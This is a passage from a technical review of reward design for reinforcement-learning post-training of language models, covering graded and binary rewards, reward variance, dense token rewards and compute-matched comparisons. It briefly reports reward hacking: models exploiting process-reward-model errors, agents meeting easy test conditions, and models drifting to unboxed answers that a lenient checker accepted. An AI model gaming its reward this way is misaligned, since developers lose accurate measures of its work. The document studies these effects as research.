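However, settling on one correct answer to a prompt cannot lower pass@k for that prompt. The drop must come from prompts that the model now solves less often, perhaps because it has settled on a method that doesn't work for them. Suppose the success rate rises from 50% to 90% on one prompt and falls from 5% to 0.1% on another. The average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 45%, but the average pass@64 falls from 98% to 53%. The collapse that Dymetman describes is a plausible cause, but a trade-off between prompts could produce the same numbers.

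As a remedy, he discusses minimising the reverse divergence, KL(filtered model‖π), which penalises a policy for missing correct answers. The simplest way to do this is to fine-tune on correct answers sampled from the reference model.

Without a KL penalty, a graded reward usually breaks the tie too, but in favour of always giving the answer with the highest score.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

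The main argument for graded rewards concerns speed. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of the rewards that a model's own answers to a prompt receive. They proved that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is 10 times higher. When the likely answers all have similar rewards, the gradient is small because it depends on the differences between those rewards. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly during training.

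Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give almost the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to write.

In a second theorem, Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate one gives a single good answer a far higher reward than all others, so training quickly makes that answer more likely. Since the variance also depends on the language model, a reward model that works well for one language model can work badly for another.

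In their main experiment, they trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Those five correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers.

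True reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation may not hold in general, since it comes from only six reward models, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

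For the first few passes, training on some of the learned reward models worked better than training directly on ArmoRM's scores, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall. High variance was not enough by itself. In a test with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and it produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the true reward.

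The theorem supports graded rewards only for some prompts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have mean m, their variance can be at most m(1 − m), and a binary reward always reaches this limit. Suppose a graded reward gives 1 to correct answers and spreads wrong ones evenly between 0 and 0.5. Compared with a binary reward, it raises the variance from 0.010 to 0.026 at a success rate of 1%, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.15 at a success rate of 50%.

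The proofs also concern the plain gradient of the penalised objective, whereas GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which compensates when that spread is small. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions still hold in experiments with GRPO. The division cannot help when the spread is exactly zero, which happens most often with a binary reward and a hard prompt.

### Grading the answers that a check treats alike

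Tao and colleagues tried to keep the reliability of a check while still getting a signal from groups in which every answer fails. Their method, HERO, uses the check to decide whether an answer is right and a reward model to grade answers within each class. In one setting, it rescales the scores of wrong answers to between −0.05 and 0.05 and those of correct answers to a similarly narrow range around 1, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

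They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers. On four benchmarks that also had easily checked answers, HERO scored 62.0 on average, compared with 58.3 for the check alone and 56.4 for the reward model alone. On two benchmarks with answers that are hard to check, HERO scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for the check alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone.

When the training problems were hard to check, training with the check alone gave a score of 47.4 on the first four benchmarks, slightly below the 48.2 of the model before reinforcement learning. Training with the reward model alone gave 55.1 and HERO gave 56.8, so most of the benefit came from using a reward model at all.

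Much of HERO's gain seems to come from grading the wrong answers, as expected from the argument about groups without a signal. Grading only wrong answers raised the score on easily checked problems from 59.4 to 61.4.

The narrow range limits the reward model's influence less than it appears to. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and HERO gives them −0.05, 0, 0 and 0.05. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and widening the range to ±0.2 would give the same advantages. Because all four answers are wrong, the reward model alone determines the update. The best wrong answer is reinforced nearly as strongly as a lone correct answer in a group of four, whose advantage is 1.73.

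HERO also changes how policies rank. Suppose correct answers earn 1. A policy that is right 50% of the time and gets 0.05 for each wrong answer earns 0.525 on average, while one that is right 52% of the time but gets −0.05 for each wrong answer earns only 0.496. The second policy ranks higher under the binary reward. A model that can always answer correctly would still do so under HERO, but a limited model might give up some accuracy to get a higher reward for its wrong answers.

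(HERO also multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores, and Tao and colleagues report that this raised the average from 60.8 to 62.0. As they write the formula, GRPO's division should cancel the weight. Either their program applies the weight after that division, or the improvement has another cause.)

Where no check exists, answers can be graded against written criteria. Bansal and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their judgements. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria for a judge model. The reward combines the judge's score with a measure of how well the search worked.

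The rewards varied within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a binary reward. Search results improved by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another relative to binary rewards. Only 18% of the measured groups had no success at all, although the paper stresses hard prompts that always fail. If the 6.5% comes from the same runs, about three quarters of the groups must have succeeded every time. Most of the extra signal may therefore have come from differences between good queries and slightly better ones. The search measure used known answers to the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would do without them.

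For longer tasks, tests can measure partial success. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 122 billion parameters to work in a Linux terminal, where one task can take more than 300 commands. At the end of each task, a program checks that task's list of conditions, and the reward depends on how many the agent has met. The reward is graded, but it is sparse because the agent receives it only after its last token, though the paper calls it dense.

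Training raised the share of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 that the model solved from 49.4% to 64.0%. An earlier run with a binary reward never did better than the model it started from. This may not be a controlled comparison, because the two runs could also have trained on different tasks. One of the project's three task collections allows only binary rewards.

The agent attempted each task only once per round, which left no group of attempts to compare, so Yang and colleagues used PPO with a critic instead of GRPO. Without normalisation within a group, the scale of the rewards affects the trade-off between tasks. The reward is the number of conditions met, not the share, so meeting 5 of 20 conditions earns more than solving a task that has only 4. A developer who cares only about solved tasks would prefer the second result.

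*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* provides the clearest test of how grading helps when successes are rare. The models had to produce a specific film quotation. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters initially did so in about 0.5% of attempts. Training with a binary reward raised this to 10%, while a reward based on edit distance raised it to nearly 50%. A larger model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts was still at 0% after training with the binary reward.

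The result reversed when the researchers first taught the small model the quotation, so that it started at 14%. The model then reached 98.7% with the binary reward and did worse with the edit-distance reward. Edit distance gives a near miss almost the same reward as the exact text, so correcting the last errors adds little reward.

### When the binary reward does better

Graded rewards can also reward the wrong thing. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) compared binary and graded rewards for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solves physics problems with diagrams. The binary reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The graded reward added four smaller terms for answer format, consistent units, well-formed symbols and respect for conservation laws. Both runs used GRPO's group normalisation with 16 answers per prompt, and Yang compared them after 60 training steps.

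| Benchmark | Before training | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the graded reward was ahead by at most 0.6 points.

Group normalisation helps to explain how the extra terms could do harm. If a graded reward gives all correct answers one score and all wrong answers a single lower score, it differs from the binary reward only by a shift and a scale, which the normalisation removes. The extra terms can therefore matter only when they separate answers that the check scores the same or put a wrong answer above a correct one. Yang argues that they mostly reorder the wrong answers and reward good form instead of good physics. In a group without a correct answer, the best-formatted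 wrong answer would be strongly reinforced. This explanation is plausible, but Yang did not test the four terms separately, so it isn't clear which of them caused the harm.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain because the comparison used a single random seed. Across three seeds, the binary reward's results on PhysReason had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so much of the 8.9-point gap there could be due to chance. The gaps of 4.9 points on OlympiadBench-Physics and 6.4 points on PhysOlym-A are more convincing, since the standard deviations there were only 1.5 and 1.7.

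The binary run's gain over the starting model on PhysReason also depended on the judge model, shrinking from 8.3 to 2.8 points with a different judge.

Yang and colleagues and Tao and colleagues reach opposite conclusions using similar algorithms and models of similar size, but the two groups graded different things. A wrong answer can have perfect formatting and consistent units without being close to the solution. The reward model in HERO specialises in mathematics and scores the whole answer, so its scores are more likely to reflect partial success. The conditions in the terminal tasks measure parts of the task itself, although an agent could still gain reward by meeting the easy ones. To limit this, Yang and colleagues removed tasks with weak tests.

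The prompts differed too. Yang removed those that the model always or never solved, about 22% of the total. A binary reward gives no signal on such prompts, so a graded reward can help most there. Removing them therefore favoured the binary reward, whereas HERO gained mainly by grading wrong answers.

The quotation experiment supports this explanation because it changed the starting success rate while keeping the task and both rewards the same. The graded reward did better when the starting rate was 0.5%, and the binary reward did better when it was 14%. But a single sentence with a known target is very different from physics or programming, where the binary reward may start to do better at a quite different success rate.

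## From 2024: dense rewards for steps and tokens, and what they cost

Checking the final answer gives the whole solution a single reward. If a model sets up a problem correctly, calculates for twenty lines and makes a mistake in the last one, GRPO makes all of those lines less likely, because every token of an answer shares the same advantage. Over many samples, the correct lines become more likely again, since they also occur in correct solutions. Dense rewards could speed this up by rewarding each step for its own contribution.

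### Where the credit for a step comes from

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps of mathematical solutions and trained a process reward model on the labels. They used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Human labels are expensive, so most later methods assign credit to steps or tokens using something already available in training.

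One source of dense rewards is the check on the final answer. A program stops a solution partway, has the model finish it several times, and counts how often the final answer is correct. Each step earns the change in this success rate. If one of four continuations succeeds before the step and three of four after it, the step earns 0.5. Singh, Chen and colleagues call this a Monte-Carlo reward in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026). Setlur and colleagues also reward progress, but measure it by how likely a separate model, the prover, is to succeed. PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, learns from labels on final answers alone and uses log-probability ratios as token rewards, much as DPO does implicitly.

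When a reward model scores an answer, its score can be divided among the tokens. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores the text after every token and gives each token the change in the score. In the paper's illustration, a model is asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse and answers "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator", with most of the credit going to "Yes".

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the reward model's attention weights to divide its score among the tokens. These weights determine how much each token contributes to the model's last internal representation, from which it computes the score. The method, attention-based credit, gives each token a share in proportion to its weight. It needs almost no extra computation, but all shares have the same sign, so a bad phrase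 in a good answer still earns a positive reward.

SCAR (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can give such a phrase a negative reward. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. For example, a reward model might score an answer's weaker phrase 1 alone, its stronger phrase 3 alone, and both together 6. The weaker phrase adds 1 if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, so it gets the average, 2. The stronger phrase adds 3 or 5, so it gets 4. The two shares sum to the full score of 6.

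An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of phrases, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional phrase. Cao and colleagues therefore group tokens into phrases or sentences and use an approximation whose required computation grows with the square of the number of groups.

### What potential-based shaping does to an answer

If γ = 1 and finished answers have a potential of 0, shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(prompt), to the total reward of every answer to a given prompt, as it did under the KL penalty. The effect of shaping on training depends on how the algorithm uses the rewards for individual tokens.

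If GRPO scores each answer by the sum of its token rewards, subtracting the group's mean score cancels the equal amount that potential-based shaping adds to each answer's score. The update is therefore the same for any potential, even one that correctly identifies every mistake.

Other policy-gradient methods credit each token with the reward still to come. From the text s_t onwards, the remaining shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s_t). If R is the original reward at the end, the token chosen after s_t gets the credit

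R − Φ(s_t).

The potential acts as a baseline, a number that depends only on the text before the token. Its average effect on the update is zero:

Σ π(a|s_t)·Φ(s_t)·∇log π(a|s_t) = Φ(s_t)·∇Σ π(a|s_t) = Φ(s_t)·∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible next tokens a. Shaping thus changes the noise in the updates but not their average.

In the example with three answers, the second and third again share their first token. The second has a reward of 1 and is three times as likely as the third, which has a reward of 2, so the expected reward after the shared token is 1.25. The table shows the credit for the token after the shared one.

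| Potential after the shared token | Credit in the second answer | Credit in the third answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | −9 | −8 |

The third answer leads by 1 in every row. With a potential of 1.25, even a single sample moves the policy in the right direction, but with a potential of 10, every sample makes its own token less likely, and only the average over many samples moves the policy toward the third answer.

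The guarantee fails if an algorithm credits each token with its own shaped reward and ignores later rewards. If the potential is 0 for the prompt and −1 after the shared token, the shared token earns −1 and the first answer earns 0. The model then learns to give the first answer, the worst of the three, even though the totals are still 0, 1 and 2. This way of assigning credit works if the potential is the expected reward under the current policy, because the credit is then the advantage. Estimates from sampled continuations meet this condition on average, since the current model writes the continuations, but values from a separate prover or reward model may not.

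### Token rewards that claim to be harmless

RED passes this test because, at full weight, its token rewards equal the original reward plus potential-based shaping. The potential is the reward model's score for an unfinished text and 0 for a finished answer. The total reward therefore changes only by the score of the bare prompt. Li and colleagues point out that this difference does not depend on the answer, so the best policy under the KL penalty also stays the same.

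The potential can be poor because the reward model was trained on people's comparisons of finished answers. A poor potential affects only the noise if the credit for later rewards is exact, but PPO also relies on its critic, and shaping can change the critic's errors.

Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering with three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. RED improved on PPO with all three. Its gain over RLOO was smaller. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers in its group, and Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to RLOO's dependence on the quality and variety of its samples. A simpler reason may be that if RLOO adds up the token rewards into one score per answer, the prompt's score cancels and RED changes nothing.

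The proof for attention-based credit has a gap. Chan and colleagues define the potential of an unfinished answer as the final score times the share of attention on the tokens so far. But an unfinished answer can lead to many different final scores, so this potential is not a function of the state. It also equals the full score at the end, rather than zero.

Chan and colleagues' conclusion about the best policy still holds, but for a different reason. The attention shares sum to 1, so adding them to the original reward doubles every answer's total. Doubling doesn't change the best policy when there is no KL penalty, but when there is one, it has the same effect as halving β. In their experiments, they avoid the doubling by mixing the two rewards with weights that sum to 1, which keeps every total unchanged.

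Cao and colleagues also cite the 1999 theorem, but they prove instead that the Shapley values leave each answer's total reward unchanged, which is enough to preserve the ranking of policies with or without the penalty.

Even when the totals are equal, the updates may differ. An algorithm can safely ignore the rewards before a token only if the token cannot change them. Attention-based credit violates this condition because the reward for an early token depends on how the answer ends. Suppose the reward model puts 10% of its attention on the shared token in the second answer and 90% in the third. The last token then gets a reward of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the second answer and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in the third. A method that credits each token only with the rewards from that token onward will favor the second answer, although the third has the higher total. Shapley values have the same problem, since the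 share of an early phrase depends on the phrases after it.

This example is extreme, and neither paper reports such a failure. But they prove invariance only for policies that maximise the total reward, and PPO's updates may not lead to such a policy.

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a token-level potential that meets the conditions. They trained a model to predict how much of an answer is still to come. Its output is near −1 when much remains and approaches 0 towards the end. Used as a potential, it would reward tokens that bring the answer closer to its end, but the shaping rewards would add up to the same total for every answer to a given prompt, so a language model would gain nothing by being brief. A direct penalty on length, however, would change the objective. They set the potential of finished answers to zero and recommend freezing the predictor,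 because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the predictor changes along with the policy. They did not train a language model with this reward.

### What redistribution gained

Chan and colleagues compared attention-based credit with the usual reward at the end and with a uniform reward, which spreads the final score evenly over the tokens. All methods used PPO with the same settings. The table shows the average reward during training.

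| Task | Reward at the end | Uniform | Attention-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

For film reviews, training with attention-based credit matched the sparse reward's best result in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, a judge model preferred the answers of the model trained this way to those of the sparse-reward model 69% of the time. But the uniform reward, which contains no information about which tokens matter, achieved most of the gain in dialogue reward. With longer film reviews, runs with the sparse reward often collapsed, while runs with any of the dense rewards remained stable. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the critic's task easier. Chan and colleagues did not search for settings that might have stabilised the sparse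 reward.

Cao and colleagues reused this code for film reviews and dialogue and measured the reward on test prompts after training. On film reviews, SCAR scored 9.27 and the sparse reward scored 6.86. In dialogue, the scores were 7.31 and 6.93. On summaries, with a different model and code, they were 4.35 and 1.60. Judge models preferred SCAR's summaries to those of the sparse-reward model 61% of the time and its dialogue answers 56% of the time.

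Here the uniform reward beat the sparse one on film reviews and lost to it in dialogue, the reverse of what Chan and colleagues found. One paper measured average reward during training and the other measured reward after it, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a ranking that depends on when reward is measured is weak evidence about which method is better. Li and colleagues found that attention-based credit did worse than plain PPO on question answering.

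SCAR's extra scoring also takes time. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with credit for single tokens and 7 with credit for phrases. In a comparison with one run per method, phrase-level SCAR still reached a higher reward than the other methods in the same GPU time.

### A bonus for good reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, reward the quality of the reasoning that precedes an answer. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 compare pairs of reasoning traces for the same problem, looking at the overall structure and at single steps. They kept only traces with correct final answers, so that the comparisons would concern quality and not correctness. A reward model trained on 103,000 such pairs gives each trace a thinking score t. With v = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

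r = v·(0.8 + 0.2·σ(t)).

This reward is graded but sparse. The comparisons are based on steps, but each response gets a single number, between 0.8 and 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

By the formula, only some of the policies that are optimal under the check alone are also optimal under this reward, so the paper's theorem that the two sets are the same is too strong. Any policy that is always correct is optimal under the check alone, but to be optimal under the new reward it must also choose the correct traces with the highest thinking score, which rules out most of these policies.

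As with HERO, a limited model could get a higher average reward by giving up some accuracy, here for better style. If it is right 86% of the time with σ(t) = 0.5, its average reward is 0.86 × 0.9 = 0.774. If it is right 85% of the time with σ(t) = 0.9, its average reward is 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.833.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation increases the influence of the thinking score. If four correct answers to a prompt have rewards of 0.82, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.98, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If two answers are wrong and the rewards are 0, 0, 0.82 and 0.98, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.99. Training can thus discourage a correct answer with inelegant reasoning more strongly than a wrong answer to another prompt.

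The experiments nevertheless showed gains for all three models. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over five science and general reasoning benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Science and general: check alone | With thinking score | Mathematics: check alone | With thinking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 | 31.1 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
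| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 24.2 |

Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 196 GPU-hours with the reward model and 176 with the check alone. The difference is small because the reward model only has to read each response, not generate new text.

### Arguments about process rewards

Setlur and colleagues reported that training with progress rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with an outcome reward model and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Singh and colleagues reported that VinePPO, which estimates the value of every reasoning step from nine continuations, reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time and outperformed GRPO.

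DeepSeek tried process rewards for R1 but left them out. According to its 2025 report, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labeling does not scale. A model trained against a process reward model also learns to exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model in response takes more computation.

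The Monte-Carlo reward avoids most of these problems. A program can cut a solution at fixed positions without deciding what a step is, the labels come from checking the final answer, and there is no reward model to exploit. Its main drawback is the compute needed to generate the continuations.

### The same budget for every method

Singh and colleagues measured this overhead in a study with 1,668 training runs on four small Qwen models and two small Llama models. They gave each method the same number of generated tokens, including continuations that the program scores and discards, whereas earlier comparisons often gave each method the same number of updates. They also compared results at equal training time. They wrote down the hypotheses and main comparisons of each study in advance. The results below are differences in accuracy, in percentage points, on 200 held-out mathematics problems.

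The Monte-Carlo reward cuts each solution at five positions and samples k continuations from each cut. Singh and colleagues add the resulting credit for each segment to GRPO's advantage. On average, this credit adds a gradient in the direction of ∇p, where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. In Davis and Recht's terms, GRPO alone maximizes a function h(p), so adding the credit changes the objective to h(p) + p. A model with unlimited capacity has the same optimum under both objectives, but the relative weight of different prompts changes somewhat.

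With Qwen2.5-1.5B and k = 4, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.5 points ahead of plain GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all tokens. With 12.25 million tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates, while the Monte-Carlo reward made only 50 and ended 14.3 points behind.

Continuations take less time per token than the rest of the run, because the program generates them in large batches and never trains on them. The Monte-Carlo run used up its tokens in 0.14 hours, while plain GRPO took 0.43 hours. When Singh and colleagues compared the two after 0.14 hours, the Monte-Carlo reward was still 7.8 points behind plain GRPO. Of the three comparisons, they had registered only the one at equal tokens in advance; the other two were exploratory.

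Fewer continuations reduced the deficit, as a later study with twelve new random seeds showed:

| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The randomness of the four continuations accounted for only about 4% of the average squared size of the updates, so most of them added very little precision. With the same number of tokens, the reward with k = 4 also scored 8 to 10 points lower on the three Qwen3 models, with three seeds each.

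Because stopping at the Monte-Carlo reward's budget might seem unfair to a method that makes so few updates, Singh and colleagues ran another study in which four dense-reward variants trained for as long as plain GRPO needed to use up its tokens. They also raised the limit on answer length from 380 to 768 tokens. The Monte-Carlo reward with k = 4 ended 3.3 points behind plain GRPO, and a variant that also trained on the continuations ended 5.2 points behind. A variant modelled on VinePPO and the reward with k = 1 were each 1.1 points behind, and for k = 1 the uncertainty ranged from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead. No variant was ahead, but the reward with k = 1, which takes the least compute of the four, may be about as good as plain GRPO in this setting.

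Learned estimates don't need the continuations. Singh and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to the language model's internal states to predict success from an unfinished solution. In one version, each token is credited with the final reward minus the prediction for the text before its segment. This is equivalent to potential-based shaping when tokens receive credit for later rewards. This version finished 0.7 points ahead of plain GRPO for the same number of tokens, although the lead appeared only at the last evaluation. Fitting the predictor lengthened training by almost a quarter, and for the same training time this version was 0.7 points behind. Subtracting the prediction may therefore have reduced the noise a little, but not enough to make up for the added time.

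Developers sometimes screen a dense reward without training, by testing whether its update points towards higher accuracy. On such a test, the Monte-Carlo reward's update had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to an independent estimate of the right direction (1 would be perfect agreement). Yet in a separate study with equal numbers of updates, any effect of giving the reward a small weight was within 3 points either way, and a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. In the runs with the large weight, the similarity stayed above 0.96 even as accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Evidently, the right direction at each stage of training did not ensure a good result after many large steps.

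A refined test that accounts for noise and token use ranked the three Monte-Carlo rewards correctly. But when Singh and colleagues used it to predict accuracy, its predictions were on average 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for each of the five rewards they checked. An error that large could hide the whole effect of a useful method.

This is the most careful comparison of computing requirements so far, but its scope is narrow. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, the budgets were 8 to 35 million tokens, and the training problems were mathematics with numeric answers. The matched-budget tests on the Llama models did not include the dense rewards. The 380-token limit cut off 73% of the first answers, so the models were partly learning to finish in time. The variants adapt published methods without reproducing them. The VinePPO variant, for instance, does not use nine continuations per reasoning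 step. In a separate series of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no dense reward beat the average gain of plain GRPO, but the budgets were not matched.

### Spending the budget on better prompts

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all succeed or all fail, so Singh and colleagues also tried to choose prompts that the model solves about half the time. For each update, they drew 24 candidate prompts and used the model's internal state to predict its success on each. They then trained on the six prompts with predictions closest to one half, plus two random ones. The predictions take one pass over the prompts and require no generated tokens.

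With the same number of tokens, Qwen3-0.6B ended 1.7 points higher with the filter than without it, and Qwen2.5-1.5B ended 0.8 points higher. With the same amount of time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5. The gains also appeared with new random seeds and on 1,543 further problems. Choosing eight of the same 24 candidates at random brought no gain, so the benefit came from which prompts the filter chose. On the other four models, the filter made no significant difference with the same pool of problems.

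The accuracy gains depended on how difficult the candidate prompts were. They appeared only when the model failed on most candidates, so that choosing those with a success rate near one half shifted training towards easier prompts. When the model succeeded on most candidates, the same rule shifted training towards harder prompts. More informative groups do not explain the pattern, because the filter raised the share of groups with both correct and wrong answers by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting at the usual learning rate, but accuracy rose only in some of them.

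Singh and colleagues noticed this after the fact and then tested it in six preregistered studies. The results matched their predictions in five, but in four of those they had predicted no gain, which was the more common outcome anyway. The strongest evidence comes from two tests that changed only the filter's target, from one half to one quarter. The filter then selected harder prompts, and its advantage disappeared. In the remaining study, they predicted a gain on Llama-3.2-1B but did not find one, so the filter has not yet worked outside the Qwen family.

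DAPO's remedy is to replace uninformative groups of answers after generating them. In tests on two Qwen3 models, this lost 1.8 points with the same number of tokens, because the discarded answers also count towards that number.

The filter mostly sped up learning. It reached plain GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens, but when Singh and colleagues doubled the budget for Qwen3-0.6B, its lead shrank from 1.9 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5. Doubling plain GRPO's learning rate improved the same model as much as the filter did. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a constant doubled rate did harm, but a rate that started at double the usual value and gradually fell to zero brought plain GRPO within half a point of the filter. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore make a new method look useful, and so can too few runs. A gain on Qwen3-1.7B with six seeds did not recur with eighteen new ones.

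### When the check is too lenient

The model was supposed to box its final answer, as is standard in mathematics. If it did not, the usual checker accepted the last number in the text as the answer. In some runs, the model gradually stopped boxing its answers. In up to 49 of the 408 evaluations in one study, accuracy was more than 10 points higher under this checker than under a strict one that counts only boxed answers.

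This is the tie that Dymetman describes for binary rewards. Boxed and unboxed answers earned the same reward, and the runs had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behavior, so nothing in the objective favored keeping the box. Models trained with plain GRPO and with the other methods drifted in this way, which could bias a comparison in either direction.

When Singh and colleagues retrained the drifting configurations with the strict checker, they found no such drift in 2,196 evaluations and no loss of accuracy.
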